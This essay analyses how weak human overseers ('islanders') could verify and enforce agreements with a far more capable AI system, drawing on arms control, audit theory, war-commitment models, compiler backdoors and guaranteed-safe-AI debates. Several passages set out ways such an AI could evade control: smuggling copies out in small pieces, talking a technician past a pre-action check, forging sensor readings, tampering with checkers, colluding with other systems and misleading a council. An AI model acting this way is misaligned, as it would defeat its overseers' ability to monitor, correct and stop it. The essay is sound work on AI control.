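The best evidence about promises on physical conduct comes from arms control. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States stationed inspectors outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors outside a plant in Utah. The Americans could X-ray containers leaving Votkinsk that were large enough to hold a banned missile. The American inspectors stayed for about two decades, with the later years covered by a different treaty.

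In inspections of this kind, known as portal monitoring, inspectors check a claim about what passes through a factory's gate instead of one about everything inside. They don't need to understand the work inside, as long as the fence has no other large exit and a missile is too big to carry out in pieces unnoticed. But a portal covers only one site. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile made by a different manufacturer. Russia denied violating the treaty, and the United States left it in 2019.

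The islanders could put a portal around the data centre, where the main concern would be the cables. A copy of the system is easier to smuggle out than a missile because software can leave in small pieces hidden inside legitimate files, but the islanders could limit how much data leaves each day. If a working copy takes up ten terabytes and the equipment lets out at most one gigabyte a day, sending a copy would take at least 10,000 days, or about 27 years, even if the system sent nothing else.

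The islanders could check this limit with a simple meter, without understanding any of the files, so it would be a much better term than "no copies anywhere". But twenty-seven years is not long for an agreement meant to last for ever, and the system may be the only one that knows how small a working copy can be. The meter also wouldn't reveal a copy that escaped before it was installed.

The INF inspections depended on the two sides being roughly equal. Each side let inspectors into its factory in return for sending inspectors to the other's. Both had built missiles for decades, so they knew what to look for in an X-ray, and both had satellites and intelligence services to watch places the portals didn't cover. A large secret programme would also have needed many people, any of whom might have refused to take part or told someone. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that AI agents would be less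 likely to refuse or tell anyone, which makes a secret breach easier.

### Testing a warhead without seeing inside

Inspectors enforcing a treaty that limits warheads need to know that a warhead is real, but its owner can't let them see the design. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, *Nature*, 2014) applies zero-knowledge proofs to physical objects. The test compares a warhead with a reference warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine.

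The equipment sends neutrons through each object and counts how many reach the detectors behind it. Those counts would reveal the design, so the owner secretly loads the detectors with counts beforehand. If the reference warhead would add 1,800 counts at a certain spot, the owner loads 3,200 there so the total comes to 5,000. A genuine warhead brings every detector to about 5,000, and the inspectors learn only that it matches. If someone has removed plutonium, some totals come out wrong.

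The owner might try to pass off a fake by loading one set of detectors to suit it. To prevent this, the owner prepares several sets, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use on which object. A set loaded for the fake gives the wrong totals if the inspectors use it on the reference warhead. Glaser (2015) puts the inspectors' confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

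In 2012, Glaser and colleagues simulated several kinds of cheating on an earlier version of the test. The comparison exposed the removal of 800 grams of plutonium and the substitution of lead or plutonium dioxide. But the researchers simulated only the tricks they had thought of, and a far better physicist might know of a material or an arrangement they had not considered. The test also cannot detect warheads that the owner never presents for inspection, so a treaty would still need some way to count them.

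Both sides have to trust the equipment. The owner needs to know that it doesn't leak secrets, and the inspectors need to know that nobody has altered it to accept fakes. Glaser and colleagues expect each side to look for weaknesses independently during its design. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, an article from the American Physical Society, reports the argument that the two sides should develop the equipment together, so that the inspectors know what they should find when it arrives. That is reasonable for two countries with experienced weapons laboratories. But if the islanders developed a detector with the system, they would understand it only as well as the system's explanations allowed.

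*Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser, 2018) describes an approach that depends less on equal skill. Its radiation detector is built around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s, and stores sensitive data on punched cards. The chip's designers could not have expected it to be used to inspect warheads, so it is unlikely to contain a hidden switch for defeating inspections. The islanders could likewise build their meters and proof checkers from parts made before the system existed. The system could not have planted anything in those parts, although it might still find flaws already in them.

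## What makes a detected breach costly

Suppose the islanders' trusted meter on the data centre's cables shows that 40 gigabytes left yesterday, when the agreed limit is one. If the council can only send a letter of complaint, the system has lost nothing and may send another 40 gigabytes tomorrow. Catching a breach gives the islanders leverage only if they can respond in a way the system would rather avoid.

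A simple model shows how much they need. Let *G* be what the system gains from a breach that nobody notices, *S* what it loses if the islanders catch it, and *p* the chance that they do. If they also undo the gain whenever they catch it, a breach is worth on average

(1 − *p*) · *G* − *p* · *S*.

The system does at least as well by keeping the agreement when this is zero or less, which means

*p* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *S*).

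The table shows the result for a breach worth 100 days of computing time.

| Penalty if caught (*S*) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | about 91% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 1% |

If a breach carries no penalty, a system that has a 99% chance of being caught still expects to gain a day of computing time, so better meters alone will never deter it.

The model may overstate how well the islanders can deter breaches, because it assumes that catching a breach cancels the gain. They can recover a stolen payment, but perhaps not an escaped copy. If the system keeps the gain either way, deterrence requires *p* · *S* to be at least *G*, and with a penalty of 10 even certain detection would not be enough. Deterrence also depends on the system's own estimate of *p*. The islanders may believe that they catch 95% of breaches, which would be enough with a penalty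 of 10. If the system has found a flaw that cuts the figure to 40%, it expects a net gain of 56 days from a breach.

### Fewer audits, harsher penalties

Inspections cost money, so the islanders want to make few of them. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies agreements in which one party knows its own income and the other can learn it only through a costly audit.

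Suppose the system sells medicine designs to the mainland and owes the island a share of the proceeds. It earns 100 in a good year and 20 in a bad one. If the contract required it to pay 40 after a good year and 10 after a bad one, and no one audited it, the system would report a bad year every time.

Under Townsend's solution, the system owes a fixed 40 unless it asks for an audit. The audit costs the system 5, and if it shows a bad year, the system owes only 10. So after a bad year, it will ask for an audit and pay 15 in all. After a good year, an audit would only confirm that it owed 40, so it pays without one. Townsend uses this to explain why some firms borrow by issuing bonds, which pay a fixed amount unless the firm goes bankrupt and must be inspected.

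He also shows that auditing only a random share of the low reports can be better still. A system that falsely reports a bad year saves 30 if it escapes an audit, so *G* is 30. With a penalty of 270, the islanders need to audit one low report in ten, and with a penalty of 2,970, one in a hundred. If there is no limit to how much a penalty can hurt, audits can be arbitrarily rare, but there must be some chance of one, because a penalty that no audit could trigger deters nobody.

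Rare audits with severe penalties would suit a small island, but a penalty can't exceed what the system has to lose and somebody can take away. Townsend assumes that an audit always reveals the truth and that the audited party then pays what the contract requires. But a system that earns 100 in a good year may be unable to pay 2,970, and the islanders may be unable to make it pay even 40.

### Withholding what the system wants

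The islanders own the data centre and its power lines, so the obvious penalty is to cut the system's electricity. This works only if the system values the electricity and can't get it elsewhere. For AI systems in general, Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, a piece of journalism, raises the question of what an AI even wants.

The islanders must also be able to bear the consequences of punishing a breach. The same system plans their power grid. If a month of reduced supply would mean a loss of 10 for the system but 50 for the island, the council may well overlook the breach, and a system that expects this will treat *S* as zero. Over the years, the system could also improve its position by building up reserves, finding another supplier, or letting the island's own engineers fall out of practice. To keep the threat believable, the islanders would have to maintain an older,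 worse way of running the grid and pay for it every year, including the years when they don't use it.

Harsher threats may not deter a breach. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that under present law an AI system is its owner's property, and a company has strong reasons to shut down or retrain one whose goals differ from its own. A fine can't make a system that already expects this any worse off. In the model, *S* is the difference between how the system fares if it keeps the agreement and how it fares after getting caught. If the system expects the islanders to switch it off in either case, *S* is zero. The islanders therefore have to give the system something worth keeping before they can threaten to take it away.

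### Help from other systems and institutions

If the islanders are too weak to punish the system, perhaps someone else will. For ordinary bargains, this could be a court. But as Salib and Goldstein explain, a court can't enforce the most important agreement, a promise by humans and AIs not to attack each other. If one side broke it and won, there might be no court left and nobody to bring the case.

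Other AI systems might act where courts could not. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on agreements between AI systems, considers an arbiter that several of them build together to judge whether each one intends to keep its commitments. The arbiter would need to be far more capable than the systems it judged, and it would have to keep improving as they did. Even a great advantage might not be enough, since no human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain, and people still mostly fail to understand a worm with 302 neurons. The arbiter would also be expensive, and the essay leaves open whether the agreements it made possible would be worth more than it cost to run.

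The islanders couldn't build such an arbiter, and the outsiders who could would need a reason to spend their own resources on a dispute over the island's waterworks. The system could offer them a better reason to stay out of it, just as two debaters with a common interest can collude against the judge. A rival of the system might also accuse it falsely, and the islanders would struggle to tell that the accusation was false.

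### Making future deals worth more than a breach

The system may also keep its word because it wants the relationship to continue. Salib and Goldstein put most of their hope in this. They begin with humans and AIs that have no enforceable agreements, and each side can either leave the other alone or try to disable it permanently. They assign illustrative payoffs:

- if neither side attacks, each gets 3,000;
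- if only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing;
- if both attack, each gets 1,000.

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and end up with 1,000 each, although both would have preferred peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein then suppose that the law allows AIs to make contracts, own property and sue. A typical deal might exchange computing time for a vaccine, and each deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals each side has more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking, and it can go on trading. The penalty for attacking is losing all those future deals.

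This works only if the future counts heavily. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that including it would generally just increase the number of deals needed. But if trade has a chance *r* of ending after each deal, the expected total is 3/*r*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *r* is below 0.06%. If *r* is higher, planning for more deals won't bring the expected total above 5,000.

Trade also doesn't remove the danger of an attack made out of fear. A side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking too, because it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If the deals will eventually be worth 6,000 to each side, a side does better by trading only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to trade too. If they will be worth 5,001, that threshold rises to 99.9%.

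Some evidence about humans supports the general idea. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Hindus and Muslims have less conflict today in Indian cities where the two groups have a history of trading with each other. They also cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as with conflict. But the people in these studies had broadly similar abilities, and each side could go on producing things the other needed.

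A stronger party can weaken this kind of penalty by finding an easier way to attack or by needing less from people. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails for a system that could reliably overpower humanity. They think trade might continue even after AIs do every job better than people, depending on what the AIs lack. An AI short of chips might pay people to look after its servers, because controlling robots would take up chips it could put to better use. But an AI short of energy would have reason to seize the energy that people need to live. The island's system wants both computing time and electricity, so the islanders would need to know which is scarcer.

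### Blocking a breach instead of punishing it

A pre-action check needs no penalty, because the system never gets *G*. Ciliberto and colleagues note that holding AI agents legally liable for their breaches wouldn't by itself give them a reason to care, and that compensation can't undo every harm. Even an agent indifferent to punishment can't make a payment that the Airlock blocks.

This works only if the system has no other way to act, as the Airlock's guarantee assumes. Suppose the Airlock rejects a request to change the chlorine dose, and the system telephones a technician and talks her into turning the valve by hand. The water is then unsafe even though the proof checker worked perfectly. If the system loses nothing when such an attempt fails, it should try whenever it has any chance of success. With *G* at 100 days of computing time, a 1% chance gives an expected gain of one day. Unless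 the islanders can close every other route, they will still need a penalty for trying to get round the check.

### When the system declines to prove

Soundness protects the clerk from accepting a false claim, but a prover can still refuse to make any claim. If the council asks for evidence that no copy is running on a certain machine, the system can reply that an inspection would expose its private work, which may be true. A guilty system will always refuse if refusing has no consequences.

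The agreement therefore has to charge for silence, as Townsend's contract does with its fixed sum. Suppose the islanders charge 900 for a proven breach but only 20 for refusing an inspection. A system that has gained 100 from a breach will refuse, pay the 20 and keep 80. To deter it, the charge for refusing must be at least as high as the gain a refusal could hide.

A penalty that high may also fall on an honest system, since some safe programs can't be proven safe. An honest system would be wise to sign only if it expects it can prove what the agreement requires. The islanders can make this easier by accepting zero-knowledge proofs where they exist, which would also prevent a dishonest system from using secrecy as an excuse for not providing a proof.

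With an Airlock, if the system stays silent, usually nothing happens and the system goes unpaid. Refusal therefore favours whichever side can hold out longer. The rule works well for buying pumps, because the island can wait another month for them, but it is a poor one for the power grid. If the system stops submitting plans, the islanders may lose power at home long before the lack of payment affects the system.

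### When the balance of power changes

Even parties that know everything about each other may be unable to keep an agreement if one of them is becoming stronger. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), which builds on James Fearon's 1995 work, examines why states go to war when some peaceful division would leave both better off. One answer is that a state can't bind itself to honour the division once it has the power to demand more.

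For example, suppose the islanders and the system share something worth 100 a year. A fight would give the winner permanent control of it but destroy a fifth of its value. At present the islanders have a 70% chance of winning, perhaps because they hold the switches. If they fight, the islanders can expect 0.7 × 80 = 56 a year and the system can expect 24. Both would prefer a peaceful split of 60 for the islanders and 40 for the system.

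Next year, however, an upgrade will raise the system's chance of winning from 30% to 60%. It could then expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 from a fight, so the islanders would have to offer it 48 instead of 40, leaving themselves 52. They can expect 56 by fighting now, so they do better to fight if they care enough about later years. Both sides would do better with a permanent split of 60 for the islanders and 40 for the system, but the system can't credibly promise to accept 40 when it could get 48.

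In general, sufficiently patient parties fight in this model if

Δ · (1 − *d*) > *d*,

where Δ is the increase in the rising party's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the value that a fight destroys. If *d* is a fifth, a sudden increase of more than 25 percentage points is enough. A more gradual rise need not lead to a fight, though the rising party can still ask for better terms each time.

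Both sides in the example know all the numbers, so even perfect checking would not reduce the problem. Proofs can establish what the system has done, but the islanders are worried about what it will do when it is stronger.

The islanders compensate the system with computing time, which could make matters worse because computing time is a source of power for an AI. Powell discusses disputes over sources of power, such as the Golan Heights, where giving up land also weakens the loser's position in the next dispute. Fearon found that if small concessions change the balance only slightly, the two sides never fight. One keeps demanding a little more, and the other is always just willing to give way. Powell shows that they may fight if a single concession, such as a mountain pass, would change the balance abruptly. For the island, that concession might be the extra processors that would let the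 system forge readings from the chlorine sensors.

### Why the humans must be believable too

In the example with the upgrade, the islanders are the ones who gain by attacking first. The system can work this out too, so it has good reason to doubt any promise they make to leave it running.

Salib and Goldstein see a serious weakness in proposals that would give AIs only basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. Such a right makes AIs better off at humans' expense, so the more generous it is, the more humans gain by abandoning it later. Salib and Goldstein also warn that people who expect AIs to become more powerful have an incentive to strike before that happens. They prefer contract rights partly because each bargain leaves both sides better off, which gives people a selfish reason to respect those rights.

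*Making deals with early schemers*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in June 2025, proposes deals with AIs that conspire against people but are too weak to have a good chance of taking over. People would pay such an AI to reveal that its goals conflict with theirs and to help guard against more dangerous systems built later. The paper treats credible commitment as a fundamental challenge, because an AI that doubts it will be paid needs a better offer. If it puts the chance of payment at 25%, for example, the offer must be four times as large as it would if payment were certain. A summary of the paper adds that AIs powerful enough to take over probably won't want a deal of this kind, so the proposal can do less for people facing a permanent capability gap.

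An AI may also find it hard to tell whether an offer is real. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes AIs as very vulnerable because people control so much of what AIs can know. The islanders' control over the system would make it easier to check, but it also makes their offers harder to believe. For example, if the islanders can restore snapshots of the system, it can't even be sure that it is hearing an offer for the first time.

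One response is to rely on promises between humans, which courts already enforce. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes a scheme in which the party making the offer signs contracts with people the AI trusts, and those people promise the AI that they will enforce the contracts on its behalf. The AI then doesn't have to believe that a court would side with it against a human. The proposal would still fail if the legal system collapsed. On an island of 300,000, the AI might also be unsure whether a judge would order the council to hand over electricity during a shortage.

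Escrow requires less trust, because the islanders give up control of the payment before the work begins. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete soon and check when they are done. If the island supplied one day's electricity in return for each day's work, either side could gain at most a day's worth by cheating before the other could stop trading. But some promises can't be divided this way. If the system wants assurance that nobody will switch it off 50 years from now, today's council can't deliver any part of that in advance, and most of the people who would have to keep the promise have not yet been elected.

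## Whether the arrangement lasts if the gap never closes

Most of the people who will have to keep the island's promises have not been born, and none of them will ever catch up with the system. Over generations, even a small yearly risk adds up. The islanders therefore need to know which risks grow with the system's lead, and whether any would shrink if the system ran out of things to invent.

### When there is nothing left to invent

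The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a civilisation technologically mature when its productivity and its control over nature are close to the maximum achievable. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Technological completion conjecture* gives his related hypothesis that if research doesn't stop, it will eventually produce every capability the laws of physics allow.

Technological maturity would not close the capability gap. The islanders might own every possible device without understanding how any of them worked. There would also still be storms, elections and new mathematics. But the system could no longer gain an advantage by inventing a new kind of chip or weapon, because there would be none left to invent.

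### An error budget for a trillion checks

Some protections don't weaken at all as the system improves. Suppose the clerk uses a statistically sound method that always accepts an honest proof and accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3. The clerk repeats each check *k* times with fresh random questions and rejects the claim after a single failure. Over *N* checks, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most

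*N* · (1/3)^*k*.

With *k* = 38 and a trillion checks, this comes to about 7.4 × 10⁻⁷, or less than one in a million. At one check a second, a trillion checks would take about 32,000 years. The prover's ability does not appear in the formula, and a million times as many checks would need only 13 more repetitions. (If the method sometimes rejects honest proofs, the clerk has to go by the majority of the results, which takes more repetitions. With a 1/3 chance of error either way, about 700 are enough.)

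No fixed number of repetitions is enough forever, because the bound grows with *N*. But the clerk can start with 39 repetitions and add one more repetition after every trillion checks. Each trillion checks then adds a third as much risk as the trillion before, so the total risk stays below 0.4 in a million no matter how long the checking continues.

The calculation assumes that the random numbers are fresh, the checker is intact and the specification stays fixed. Repetition can't make up for a failure of any of these. A corrupted checker, for example, can accept a false claim in all 38 repetitions as easily as in one. If there is a 1% chance each century that someone corrupts the checker unnoticed, the chance over a thousand years is nearly 10%, about 100,000 times the whole error budget. Better security for the checker would therefore reduce the islanders' risk far more than a 39th repetition.

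An honest system may even get better at proving that it has complied as the gap grows. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported tests in which people wrote a specification and an AI wrote both the program and the proof. The AI succeeded in 27% of cases in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, a language designed for checking programs. He conjectures that more intelligent neural networks can turn a larger share of their knowledge into code that can be verified this way.

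### Terms that outgrow their readers

Longer proofs need not be much of a problem for the islanders. The 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis took minutes to check. If checking time grows in proportion to length, a proof a thousand times as long would take about 54 hours on the same machine.

Longer terms are a more serious problem because people have to read them. Suppose the agreement starts with 5,000 lines of formal definitions and grows by 5% a year as the system invents things that need describing. A careful reader who manages 25,000 lines a year can keep up with the additions for about 94 years. A second reader would extend this by only 14 years. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make sure it leaves nothing out. Once nobody can read the whole text, the islanders have to trust that help too.

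The terms can also stop serving their purpose. If a parasite that chlorine doesn't kill reached the reservoir in 80 years, the system could keep every dose within the legal range while people fell ill.

The islanders would then need to change the terms. Tegmark and Omohundro propose "provable meta-contracts", which set formal rules, such as a voting procedure, for changing other contracts. These rules would stop the system from rewriting the chlorine clause by itself. But the system could still persuade the council to vote for a harmful amendment, and proof that the clerk counted the votes correctly would not show that the councillors understood what they were voting for. Whenever the islanders updated the other promises, they would depend on the promise not to mislead the council, which they have no good way to enforce.

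*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending proposals of this kind, suggests approving an AI for only a limited time. It also recommends a monitor that compares events with the predictions of the model used in the safety proof, and hands control to a simpler backup when they differ. This setup would suit the pumps, which could return to an older program, but it would not have caught the parasite unless someone had thought to measure it.

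### Tools built by the stronger party

The error budget assumes the checker is intact, which is hard to guarantee if the system also supplies the island's software and chips. Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) describes how to hide a flaw where nobody reading the program will find it.

He started with a compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into machine code.

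1. He altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled the login program of the Unix operating system, it secretly made that program accept a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would soon have noticed.
2. He added a second alteration, which took effect when the compiler compiled a new copy of itself and inserted both alterations into the copy.
3. He compiled this version, installed it, and removed both alterations from the source code.

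From then on the source code was clean, but every compiler built from it still contained the flaw. Ken Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code protects people who run code they can't trust. He added that such flaws are harder to find at lower levels, and almost impossible to detect in the instructions built into a processor. According to *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, on the blog Schneier on Security, the victim of his demonstration noticed nothing even when examining the machine code, because the compiler had also rigged the tool that displayed it.

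For 20 years many people thought there was no defence. David A. Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, his 2009 dissertation, gave one. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled itself, it works as follows:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler. This produces a new compiler.
2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source code again.
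3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

The compiler from the first step will usually look different from the suspect one, because compilers translate the same source code differently. But if both do what the source code describes, they must produce identical output when they compile that code. A hidden alteration would make the outputs differ unless the second compiler contained a matching one. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including one deliberately corrupted.

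Wheeler points out on his web page about the method that an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler used in the test, while the defender can choose them after the attack. The islanders can use this advantage only if they have a compiler that the system did not write, so they should keep one from before the system existed. They must also be able to read the source code, because a match shows only that the source code and the machine code agree. If the source code is harmful, the suspect compiler will still pass.

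*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* includes a 2009 mailing-list exchange in which Evron told Wheeler that one can keep questioning the chain of trust forever, until at some point one takes something on blind faith. For the islanders, that point would probably be the hardware. Wheeler accepts that testing whether two chips are identical is fundamentally harder than testing whether two files are. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a sabotaged processor called A2, which a single employee at a chip factory could create by adding as little as one tiny component. An X-ray technique reported in 2019 might let designers inspect a whole chip without damaging it, but the islanders would need an X-ray machine they could trust.

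They could use old chips instead, as the warhead inspectors did with the 6502. But chips wear out. If half fail every 30 years, a stock of a thousand will be down to one after about 300 years, so the islanders would have to learn to make simple processors themselves. But simple processors can't do much. Checking the original proof of the Riemann hypothesis takes about 50 gigabytes of memory, roughly 760,000 times what a 6502 can address. An interactive proof might let a small machine confirm that a large one ran the check correctly, but the efficient protocols save time only when much of the work can run in parallel.

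Even a trustworthy checker can't show that a proof about a pump controller describes the one installed at the waterworks. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that someone would have to keep inspecting the machine, down to its transistors and wires. The essay defending guaranteed safe AI answers that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a particular device if the hardware resists tampering. This is a reasonable answer between parties of similar ability, but the islanders would be relying on hardness assumptions and tamper-proof seals that a much stronger party might defeat.

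Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof "but not the proof-checker". People have already begun to let AI write checkers too, since Claude wrote the Lean checker con-leche under human supervision. Con-leche's proof of soundness made this a sensible step. But if every later checker's soundness proof relies on the checker before it, people will need to keep at least one checker that they built and can still understand.

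### When people have less to withhold

The islanders' hold on the system may weaken even if every check keeps working. In the earlier model, deterring a breach worth 100 with a penalty of 900 required a 10% chance of detection. If the penalty halves every 20 years as the system finds other sources of power and computing time, it falls to about 28 after a century, and the islanders must then catch 78% of breaches to deter the system.

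*Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, describes a similar loss on a larger scale. He expects AI that is faster, smarter and cheaper than people to replace them in the economy, then in decisions, and finally in control of civilisation. None of this requires the AI to break an agreement. No clause in the islanders' agreement would stop them from losing their engineers because asking the system was always cheaper.

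In Aguirre's *Control Inversion*, a human chief executive experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of a rapidly growing company, so a year of the company's business feels like a week. At that ratio, a council on the island that met monthly would be like a board that met every four years. A pre-action check would be unaffected because it runs at computer speed, but a decision to cut the system's power would come very late.

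Tegmark and Omohundro hope to avoid the need for penalties with secure hardware that makes a breach physically impossible. That hardware must stay out of the system's control. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies, warns that a strategic advantage can make formal checks and balances irrelevant, because the stronger party typically rebuilds its surroundings to suit itself. If the island's system gained control of the factories, transport and repairs, the checking hardware could become irrelevant in the same way.

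### What would stop changing

Technological maturity would help with some of these problems. If the chance of failure stays at 1% a century, the arrangement has about an even chance of lasting 6,900 years and will almost certainly fail eventually. If the chance starts at 1% and halves each century as inventions run out, the total risk never exceeds 2%. Whether the arrangement lasts therefore depends on whether each risk shrinks towards zero or only stops growing.

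The length of the terms would probably become less of a problem. The text would grow more slowly with no new devices to describe, and the islanders could take centuries to work through the backlog. They might still fail to see what thousands of clauses allowed when combined.

Unforeseen circumstances would become less common but would still arise, for example as parasites evolved and towns grew. Any loophole already in the text would also remain, and the system could keep looking for it.

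Maturity would help hardware design most. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that a device can detect every physically possible attack. Before maturity, such a proof might rely on incomplete physics. Afterwards, a complete list of attacks could exist, and a design that withstood them all would stay secure. But worn-out parts would need replacing, and each replacement would give the system another chance to tamper with the checker.

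Once technology matured, Powell's reason for striking first would become weaker, since neither side would expect a new invention to shift the balance suddenly. However, the system could still save electricity, buy land and win people over, none of which requires new technology. If the islanders had already lost their means of punishing a breach by then, they might never regain them.

The weaker minds might not know when maturity had arrived, because they couldn't tell whether a system had stopped inventing things or had only stopped revealing them.

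### Which premise each side disputes

Writers on superintelligence disagree about how much can be guaranteed, partly because they are considering different kinds of AI. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes how people could get work of superintelligent quality from AI services that each perform a limited task, such as translation, without creating a single agent that pursues its own goals. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds shares many of Dickson's doubts about proofs.

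| Source | Expectation | What it disputes in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro | Proofs can bind a system of any intelligence | None of the six premises outright, though they treat trustworthy sensors (premise 4) as unsolved |
| Drexler | People can use very strong AI without trusting it as an agent | The starting assumption that the stronger party is a single agent with its own aims |
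| Aguirre | Superintelligent agents would absorb power | That people could block or punish a breach (premise 5), and that this would last (premise 6) |
| Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds | Proofs cover models, not the world | That important terms can take checkable form (premise 3), and that evidence can tie them to real machines (premise 4) |

Tegmark and Omohundro support their view with a result in logic, Gödel's completeness theorem. They argue that every computer has a finite number of possible states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find it. The inference from a missing proof to a possible violation is sound for a finite machine, because in principle one could check every state. But a machine with only 1,000 bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹ states, so a proof might exist and still be too long for anyone to write. A way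 to violate the property might be just as hard to find. The argument also covers only the machine as modelled, and critics start with this limitation.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out the approach that Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds criticise. It combines a safety specification, a mathematical model of the world, and a verifier that checks whether the AI meets the specification within the model. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the real world. Dickson cites the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers proved that it was free of certain internal faults, but the proof covered no other risks, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to Mars missions to software.

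Dickson also doubts that anyone could prove a virus harmless. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The essay defending the approach replies that a cautious model need not predict everything. Showing that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell would be enough to guarantee that it can't infect people. This test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a body.

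This is a good reply where a simple limit captures what people care about, as with chlorine. According to the essay, the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do, so it offers little help with the promise not to mislead the council. It is also meant only for AI that can't discover and exploit new physical principles. The island's system might well be able to do that until it reaches maturity, and even after that, the islanders' model would be safe from surprises only if they had also learned the final physics.

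In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young reports a proof that even simplified forms of an AI checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, or among the hardest problems in NP. This is less of a problem for the islanders than it sounds, because "yes" answers to problems in NP have short certificates, and the difficulty falls mainly on the party that has to find them.

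Drexler's proposal would remove the need for an agreement, since a translation service isn't owed any spare computing time. He argues that collusion between superintelligent systems is fragile and that people can readily disrupt it, which is more hopeful than the earlier example of two debaters with a common interest. But he claims only that his approach reduces the problem of controlling agents. His proposal is also advice about what to build, and the islanders already depend on an agent.

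The same difficulty limits what the islanders can take from Tegmark and Omohundro, who would never deploy a system like the islanders' own. In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, people use advanced AI only in the form of code that carries its own proof. Tegmark compares this to asking a scientist who has discovered a better way to fly a rocket to write it down as a program instead of flying the rocket. The islanders could use this approach for the pump controller, but not for the system that designed it.

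Aguirre accepts that formally verified systems, built with extreme care and expanded gradually, might offer a technical route to controlled superintelligence, though he thinks this would require an almost complete reversal of current priorities. His idea of control is also more demanding than the island's agreement, since people must be able to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. The agreement depends mainly on limiting the system's behaviour. Even if Aguirre is right that people could not control the system as a whole, a few narrow terms might therefore hold for as long as people could keep it from controlling the checkers, meters and switches.
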